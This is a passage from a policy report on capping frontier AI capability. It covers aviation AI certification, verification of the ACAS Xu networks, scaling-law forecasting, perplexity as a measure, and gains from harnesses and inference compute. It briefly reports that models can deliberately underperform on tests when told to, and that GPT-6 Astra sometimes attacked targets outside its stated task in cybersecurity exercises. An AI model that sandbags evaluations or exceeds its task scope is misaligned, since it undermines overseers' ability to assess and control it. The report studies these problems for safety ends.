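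EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. Reinforcement learning is difficult to assure because there may be no fixed set of examples to inspect. The system generates its own experience, often in a simulator, and developers must then show that the simulator represents the real world. Developers of frontier models also use reinforcement learning heavily.

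The draft also, in effect, caps generality. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes EASA as placing artificial general intelligence outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft covers large language models, but strictly limits how critical their use may be. The cap on generality constrains the industry little as long as there is no demand for general intelligence in cockpits.

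EASA also proposes giving systems credit for the accidents they would prevent, a change that critics of a cap might welcome. Certification has traditionally given no such credit. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its possible failures would otherwise require, though never where the failure would be among the most catastrophic. The rule C ≤ A(t) does not account for such benefits unless whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has already weighed them.

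None of these texts is binding yet. A maker who can't wait can apply under special conditions, which are extra requirements a regulator writes when the ordinary rules don't cover a new feature of a product. EASA said in 2023 that it was already applying its first two concept papers this way. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

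### Learned and learning systems in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, is a plan of work, not a set of certification rules. Its guiding principles include using existing regulation where possible and not personifying AI (FAA, 2024). The second principle matters legally because the FAA holds the designer and the developer responsible for meeting the requirements, whatever the system has learned.

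The most important principle for a cap is the distinction between learned and learning AI. Developers train a learned system, freeze its parameters and test the frozen version, which then flies unchanged. A learning system continues to adapt in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that such adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile.

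Test results apply only to the parameters that were tested, so even an adaptation that improved performance would leave the system without a valid test record. Twenty aircraft that learned separately would soon carry twenty different systems, none with its own test record. Freezing the parameters helps keep g, the gain in capability after assessment, close to zero in the inequality F + e + g ≤ A(t). The maker can still train a better network on the ground, but must then assure the new version.

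According to the blog post *Static vs. Dynamic*, the FAA expects work on assuring learning systems to stay in a discovery phase for more than three years. This leaves only learned systems as realistic candidates for US certification for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues consider the US and European approaches complementary but different, so a maker who wants to sell in both markets may have to meet two sets of expectations.

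### The unfinished joint standard

A common industry standard would narrow that difference. In 2019, EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the US standards body SAE International formed a joint committee with members from industry, public authorities and universities. The committee is drafting guidance on developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

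The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave the committee's target for publication as June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information, the use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require all have a target of June 2027.

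By that October, after seven years, the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. Part of the delay may be ordinary committee work, but it is still a reason to doubt that the assured level of frontier models, A(t), will rise quickly. A(t) rises only when people agree on what counts as evidence, and agreement should be easier in aviation, where the networks are much smaller and have fixed tasks.

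### A worked example: the ACAS Xu networks

Engineers can prove how some small networks behave instead of only testing them on sample data. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of the best advice for each kind of encounter, but the table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues checked these prototype networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

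Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn, and a strong left or right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers.

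Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that such a system should have. One is that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof works by looking for an exception:

1. Translate "near and approaching from the left" into a range for each of the five inputs.
2. Write the network as a set of equations and conditions.
3. Add the opposite of the desired property, namely that some other advice scores at least as well as a strong right turn.
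4. Have a program search for inputs that satisfy all of this at once.

If such inputs exist, the program returns them as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for every encounter in the range, including those no tester would have thought of.

The search is hard because each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the obstacle to scaling up such proofs. Reluplex chooses between a neuron's two cases only when the search requires it, and for many neurons it never does. This let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could.

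Computing time varied widely between properties. Proving for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching took about eight hours in total. Another property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the intruder is far away and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four. A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in such an encounter, had counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Ordinary testing might have missed some of these.

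The proofs cover only the properties that someone thought to write down. They also cover only the network's advice, and whether a strong right turn prevents a collision depends on the sensors, the wind and how the aircraft responds. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so a rounding error could in principle make a proof invalid. Even so, the proofs are much better evidence than a clean test record. Katz and colleagues could obtain them because the inputs were a few physical quantities and aviation experts knew what good advice looks like.

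### How far the method carries over to general-purpose models

Aviation's method depends on knowing in advance what a system is for and where it will operate. After a general-purpose model is released, people decide what to use it for and can type anything into it, so its developer has no operational domain to judge the training data against. The developer also can't assign a severity class to a wrong answer, since the same kind of mistake might spoil a poem in one use and lead to a wrong prescription in another.

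Aviation also has one regulator in each market with the power to refuse a certificate. Frontier AI largely lacks such a regulator. Legislators could create one, as Amodei proposes, but they could not write a specification for a model that people use for almost everything.

The natural reply is to certify particular uses of the model. An airline that wants a language model to sort maintenance reports by urgency can specify the function, the form of the reports and the harm a wrong label would do. EASA applies this logic in its conditional opening to language models and in its treatment of software tools. It writes that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a very capable model could draft flight software as long as engineers then traced and tested every line under DO-178C. But the tests would have to be thorough,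 and their designers mostly meant them to catch honest mistakes, not flaws that a clever author had hidden on purpose.

The reply is sound for many useful applications, but specifying a narrow use doesn't limit what the model can do. An ACAS Xu network can return only five scores, whereas GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its stated task in the UK institute's cybersecurity exercises. Engineers have to enforce the limits in the software around the model, for instance by letting it choose only from a fixed list of labels and giving it no other access. A maintenance sorter can work that way, but an agent that runs a company's servers can't, because most of its value comes from its freedom to act.

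Certifying uses also misses the dangers that arise before anyone has approved a use. A prototype aircraft in a hangar endangers few people, but a newly trained frontier model already carries risks from theft and internal use. A cap on training is meant to reduce these dangers, but a regulator can apply it only with evidence about the model as a whole, which aviation's method does not supply.

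## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

A developer can keep to a cap on training only if it knows, before the run starts, roughly what the run will produce. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a new model will predict text, but much less accurately what it will be able to do. The error in forecasting capabilities is e in the inequality F + e + g ≤ A(t), so it helps determine how far below the cap a careful developer has to aim.

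### Scaling laws

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which later training turns into an assistant or an agent. Researchers score a base model by its loss, also called log-perplexity. At each position in a test text, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of 0.

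By 2020, researchers had found that the loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. They call the relationship a scaling law:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b).

Here C stands for training compute, though it stands for capability in the rule for the cap. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no text is perfectly predictable. The number a sets how far above L0 the loss of a small training run ends, and b sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows.

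To forecast a large run, a developer trains a series of small models by the same method, fits the curve to their losses and extends it. Suppose that runs of 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute end with losses of 2.00, 1.50 and 1.25. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 1.00, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to that floor (b is about 0.15). A run of a million units should then end with a loss of about 1.125.

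OpenAI used smaller models to predict some of GPT-4's performance, according to the model's 2023 technical report. It trained each of them with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, and used the results to forecast GPT-4's loss on the same code. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

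A scaling law holds only for the method used to train the small models it was fitted to. If the developer changes the data or the architecture, it has to train a new series of small models, and these may not show the effect of a technique that helps only at large scale.

### Why predictable loss does not give predictable ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any dangerous skill. The loss might fall by 0.01 because the model got slightly better at punctuation, or because it learned to recognise a kind of software flaw. The scaling law predicts the size of the fall but not what the model learned.

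Long tasks make forecasting harder still. Take a task of 50 steps, all of which must be correct, and let the model get each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p⁵⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

A steady improvement in the per-step success rate from 90% to 99% turns a task that the model almost always fails into one that it usually completes. Near the top of that range, misforecasting the per-step rate by one percentage point changes the forecast success rate for the whole task by a factor of about 1.7. If a developer expects 97% per step and gets 99%, the model completes the task nearly three times as often as expected.

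Tests on weaker models give little warning that a stronger model will succeed at a long task. If a weaker model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a 50-step task right, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and may record the task as beyond the model. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, and because one early misunderstanding can spoil many later steps.

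### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, arithmetic, the GPT-3 family's scores on problems such as three-digit addition stayed close to zero while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

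In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If only an exact answer counts, a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Using more test questions, they also found that small models did better than chance at arithmetic that had seemed beyond them.

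The table above is consistent with both papers, because p rises smoothly while success on the whole task rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues give developers a way to anticipate an ability by tracking partial successes, but only if someone has thought to test for that ability. Much of the harm also depends on complete success. An attack on a server that gets 49 of 50 steps right may achieve nothing, while a stronger model that completes all 50 may take over the machine.

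### How often forecasts of ability have held

Researchers have since tested how well forecasts of particular abilities work, mostly on public benchmarks with known answers. In 2024, David Owen of the research group Epoch extended the trends of existing models to models with ten times the compute. His forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Errors in both directions partly cancel in an average, so a broad score is easier to forecast than the single skills that safety cases usually concern.

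Akshita Bhagia and colleagues made better forecasts the same year by training a ladder of small models, using about 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. Their forecasts were within 2 points of both models' scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed results for 46 tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. In late 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported better results from fitting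 a curve directly from compute to test scores, without using the loss. However, they kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed, so their finding doesn't conflict with Lourie's warning about changes in the set-up.

In another paper, from 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives the right answer may rise from 20% to 30%, but the model will still get the question wrong if it gives a wrong answer 35%. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, and the loss doesn't measure those.

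Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning small models on a particular task made performance on it jump at a lower level of general capability. They could use these fine-tuned models to predict whether the ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. A developer working under a cap could therefore fine-tune today's model on a hazardous task to find out what the next one may do without fine-tuning. But four times the compute is a short range for prediction, and the developer still has to know which task to choose.

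### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its models' perplexity on text held out from training, which developers normally keep secret. He argued that pretraining creates most of a model's underlying intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring it out. OpenAI has long tracked perplexity for this reason. Pachocki wants other developers to publish their figures too, as a basis for common limits.

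The table below combines the values in Pachocki's post with two from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assuming natural logarithms, the middle column converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or abilities |
|---|---|---|
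| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known that these abilities would appear at these values. His best example is the mathematical results. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to old problems one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would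 appear where on OpenAI's chart.

The figures also show how quickly a developer could reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, analyses the 13 models on the chart. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing research. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could follow as soon as 2027. If he is right, developers will keep changing their methods, and each change will make earlier scaling curves less reliable for predicting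 new models' performance.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that larger and better pretraining still improves models. This conclusion is more modest than Pachocki's, and the data support it better.

### Criticism of perplexity as a measure

Pachocki listed four weaknesses of the measure himself, which Mint quotes in full, and his critics have enlarged on most of them.

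Developers' scores are hard to compare because each company trains on its own mixture of data and tests on its own texts. Microsoft's AI chief also raised this objection, according to PYMNTS. Even on the same text, the score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 270. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 270, the models score 0.90 and 1.00 per token, a bigger difference than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for differences in tokenizers, but not in data.

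Perplexity also does not directly measure performance on the tasks people care about. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. If a new model is more confident than an old one, its accuracy must rise enough to match, or its perplexity will be worse. For example, a model that gets 8 out of 10 yes-or-no questions right and always gives its chosen answer a 70% chance has a loss of 0.53. A second model that gets 9 right but is always 99.9% sure has a higher loss, 0.69, because its one mistake is penalised heavily. A cap based on perplexity would treat the more accurate model as the less capable one. Such extreme overconfidence is unlikely in a base model, because pretraining penalises it, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat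 small differences in perplexity as meaningful.

Perplexity doesn't reflect gains made outside pretraining, which is its most important weakness as the basis for a cap. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do much more, but its perplexity doesn't fall. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity score in OpenAI's own data, though they were released nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. He still considers the measure highly useful, provided nobody relies on it alone.

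The last weakness is that the floor, L0, is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's test data were 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would cover half the remaining distance. If it were 0.3, the same fall would cover only a fifth. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small improvements in perplexity will mean large gains in intelligence. Regulators would then have to detect very small differences in score, which takes a lot of test data, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

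The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the chart's shape, years of slow progress followed by a steep fall, may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. The choice of test data could be one cause. All the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so if the company had recently put more code into its training data, the score would improve faster than the models' general ability. Other developers' figures for the same period would help show whether the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, even if at first people can only compare models from the same company.

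Developers now want a low score, but a cap would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to want a strong model with a high score. The developer could pretrain without the material that most resembled the test and add it later. An outside body could make this harder by keeping a varied set of test texts secret.

Despite all this, a perplexity limit would be unusually easy to obey. A scaling law predicts the loss before the run, and the developer can watch it fall during the run and stop at the agreed value. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to set limits around. Choosing the value is harder. A limit of 0.70 would be a decision to pause before a range in which OpenAI expects surprises. It would not rest on evidence that models at 0.71 are safe and those at 0.69 are not, so a separate argument would be needed that models just above 0.70 are safe.

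### Safety margins and tests during training

If forecasts of ability are unreliable, a developer can plan a less capable model to leave a margin for error. Suppose a regulator allows a model to succeed at the 50-step task no more than 30% of the time. A developer forecasts that its next model will complete each step 97% of the time, which gives a 22% success rate on the whole task. But if the forecast may be one percentage point too low, the success rate on the task could be 36%, so the developer has to plan a smaller run. With a forecast of 96% per step, the same error would raise the task success rate only to 22%, which is within the limit.

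The margin has to reflect how large past forecast errors have been. With average errors of 18 points for individual tasks, a developer planning a run ten times larger than its last would need a very wide margin and would give up a lot of useful capability to keep it. The developer also can't calculate a margin for an ability that nobody has listed.

The alternative is to forecast less and measure more. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. They can test it for dangerous abilities and continue only if it passes. Let M be the capability measured at a checkpoint, m the amount by which the test may understate it, and d the most the model could gain before the next checkpoint. Training may continue only if

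M + m + d + g ≤ A(t).

With A(t) at 70 and g at 10, as in the earlier example, and with m at 2 and d at 1, the developer may continue training while M is no higher than 57. When it relied on a forecast with an error of 5, it could aim no higher than 55. The gain over forecasting is larger when the forecast is less accurate, because d covers only a short stretch of training. An ability that appears suddenly when researchers compare models of very different sizes can also look gradual from one checkpoint to the next. If success per step rose by one percentage point between checkpoints, testers would see success on the 50-step task rise from 8% to 13%, 22% and then 36%, and could stop training in time.

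Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), including during a training run. Fourfold is a wide interval compared with the examples above, but a serious test of a dangerous ability can take weeks, which makes it harder to test more often.

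Testing a raw checkpoint can also underestimate the finished model. The checkpoint is a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so it may fail at tasks the finished model will manage. Developers also usually adjust the parameters in smaller steps towards the end of training, which improves the model noticeably, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks this improvement. Testers can deal with both problems by taking a copy, finishing its training quickly and fine-tuning it on the hazardous tasks. Any capabilities they still fail to bring out add to m.

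The duty to stop is the hardest part to enforce. By the time a test gives a worrying result, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the run, and if the result is ambiguous, it can argue for continuing. This is a good reason to set the pass mark before training starts and to let someone outside the company decide whether the model has met it. The rule also has to cover the checkpoint that failed, because somebody could steal it. The developer could delete it and go back to the last one that passed.

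## How a model gains capability after it has been assessed

A developer that stops training in time can still end up with a model above the cap, because a model's capability depends on the instructions, tools, software and computing time people give it as well as on its parameters. The inequality F + e + g ≤ A(t) allows for this with g, the capability a model may gain after its assessment. Freezing the parameters keeps g close to zero for an aircraft's neural network, but it limits g much less for a language model, because users can change almost everything else its capability depends on.

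### Ways to improve a finished model

The easiest way to get more capability from a model after it has been assessed is prompting. A user can put a few solved examples in front of a question or ask the model to reason step by step. Neither changes the model's perplexity. Tools such as a calculator or a web browser make up for things the model does badly on its own.

Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, runs the model in a loop. It carries out each action the model chooses, returns the result, stores notes and prompts the model for the next step. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other parts of a modern scaffold, including calls to other models, methods for choosing among several answers, and steps in which the model criticises or summarises its own work.

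Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but needs far less computing power than the original training. It can also restore knowledge that a developer has removed. With reasoning models, a user can pay for more tokens to let the model reason for longer.

Many copies of a model can divide up a job or attempt the same one. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts have more than 99%. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a scientist with a hundred research plans may not know which one is good. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that this difficulty limits how much general-purpose agents benefit in practice from parallel attempts.

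### Compute-equivalent gain

A better score on a maths test is hard to compare with a better score on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They start with a model trained with compute C and note its score with the improvement. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model of the same family would have needed to reach that score without it. The gain is

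C′ / C.

Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests is more than 20.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
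|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | above 26 on one group of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | above 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | above 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | unchanged |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | above 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Rating 100 attempts and submitting the best | above 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
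| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | above 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are rough and describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had reasons to choose tests that made their results look good. A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times when people judged how well it followed instructions, but it gave no gain on many standard language tests. A narrow gain still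 matters for a cap if it is in a hazardous field.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same measure to reasoning models and estimates that OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a test of advanced science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Extra training in reasoning and longer thinking at the time of use seemed to contribute about equally. Epoch had little data and had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, so only the rough size of the gain deserves much confidence.

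Newer scaffolds don't always bring large gains. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently a model uses computing power when it runs research experiments, a different quantity from Davidson's. A special scaffold made Claude Opus 5 about 1.4 times as efficient, but raised total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

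### How two improvements can use up a margin

Suppose that a regulator certifies a model with a tenfold margin, meaning that a model trained with ten times the compute would just reach the assured level. After release, users give the model a new set of tools worth a factor of 5, and then a better scaffold worth a factor of 3. If the two improvements are independent, their gains multiply:

5 × 3 = 15.

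The model now performs like one trained with 15 times the compute, which is 1.5 times the limit, though its parameters have not changed since it was certified.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain on a single task is smaller than the product of the separate gains, because a second improvement often fixes problems that the first has already fixed. If the scaffold adds only a factor of 1.5 once the tools are in place, the total gain is 7.5 and the model stays within its margin. It passes the limit only if the scaffold still adds more than a factor of 2. Davidson and colleagues didn't have enough data to estimate how quickly returns diminish, so a regulator would be wise to assume that gains multiply until someone has tested the combination.

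### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

Changing the harness can affect performance more than changing any setting of the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

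The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model can retain. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

The difference in reasoning settings explains almost none of the gap between the two headline scores. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at the maximum setting, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

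OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled once the company's harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports in September nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, rather than the thirteen times that this comparison implied.

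If a regulator had set a limit of 80% on this test, Astra would have been within the limit on one harness and over it on the other. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, but the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a cap because it is closer to what users can get from the model.

Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two coding models on 50 tasks with three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by no more than 8 percentage points, though it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Forgetting probably hurts performance more in the ARC-AGI-3 games than in most coding tasks. But nobody can tell how much the harness matters for a given hazard without trying several.

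### How scores rise with the reasoning budget

Testers usually stop a model after a set number of tokens to keep costs down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with larger budgets. It measures capability by the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, for the best models on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, this length rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In one larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

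A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. Newer models also make better use of large budgets than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget can increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

The effect of more inference compute depends on the kind of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from the same institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised compute budgets above the levels that published tests typically use. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They rose by only 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software engineering tests, which people already run with large budgets, and by 0.3 points on a medical test.

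Feedback seems to explain part of the gain from a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Hacking provides this kind of feedback without a tester, since an attack either works or fails. Cybersecurity is therefore one of the fields where testing with a low budget is most misleading.

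A common solution is to give the model more computation until its score stops rising. METR (2026) notes that this gives no definite answer if the score never levels off. When McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models 50 million tokens for each cybersecurity task, all ten were still improving at the limit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* did find that performance levelled off as agents worked longer on one attempt, and that further computation often made it worse. A tester can therefore hope to find the most a model can do in some fields, but in others can only report how the score rises with computation.

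### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what it shows in a test. It corresponds to m in the rule for testing during training. A low budget, a poor harness or a failure to fine-tune widens it. In principle, m covers abilities the model already had during the test, while g covers what people add afterwards. When a user later gets more out of the model than the testers did, it is often impossible to tell whether m or g was too small. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since better testing reduces m but can't anticipate tools that don't exist yet.

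Deliberate underperformance also widens the gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes do badly on purpose when told to, but found no evidence that they had done so unprompted. Such behaviour would especially undermine the method of raising the budget until the score levels off, because the score of a model that is holding back may level off just as it would if the model had reached its limit. The hidden ability could then far exceed any margin based on the usual gains from tools and prompts.

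### How to keep a certificate valid

One remedy is to certify a whole configuration instead of a model. The certificate would list the parameters, the tools, the harness, the reasoning setting, the token budget and the number of copies that may work together. Anyone who changed one of these would need a new assessment, much as an aircraft maker has to show that a network still works once it is installed. This suits a finished product such as a customer-service agent better than a general model, because thousands of companies build their own harnesses around a general model and change them often. A regulator could exempt small changes, but changing two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

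A safety margin covers changes that nobody has listed. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best improvements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and applying safeguards below the level considered dangerous. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Low pass marks like these are easy to apply, but they don't correspond to a fixed amount of training compute, so it is hard to tell how many later improvements they allow for.

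Any margin also runs out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining raise efficiency about threefold a year. If all these improvements worked on an existing model, they would use up a tenfold margin in about 25 months. Regular reassessment would let the regulator restore the margin or restrict the model before then.

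Anthropic's policy has always included a schedule of this kind. The first version, from 2023, required tests during training and new tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. From October 2024, the company instead retested once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. The February 2026 rewrite centres on risk reports, which the company planned to publish every three to six months. A model improving threefold a year would gain a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six, so the gain over either interval is well within a tenfold margin.

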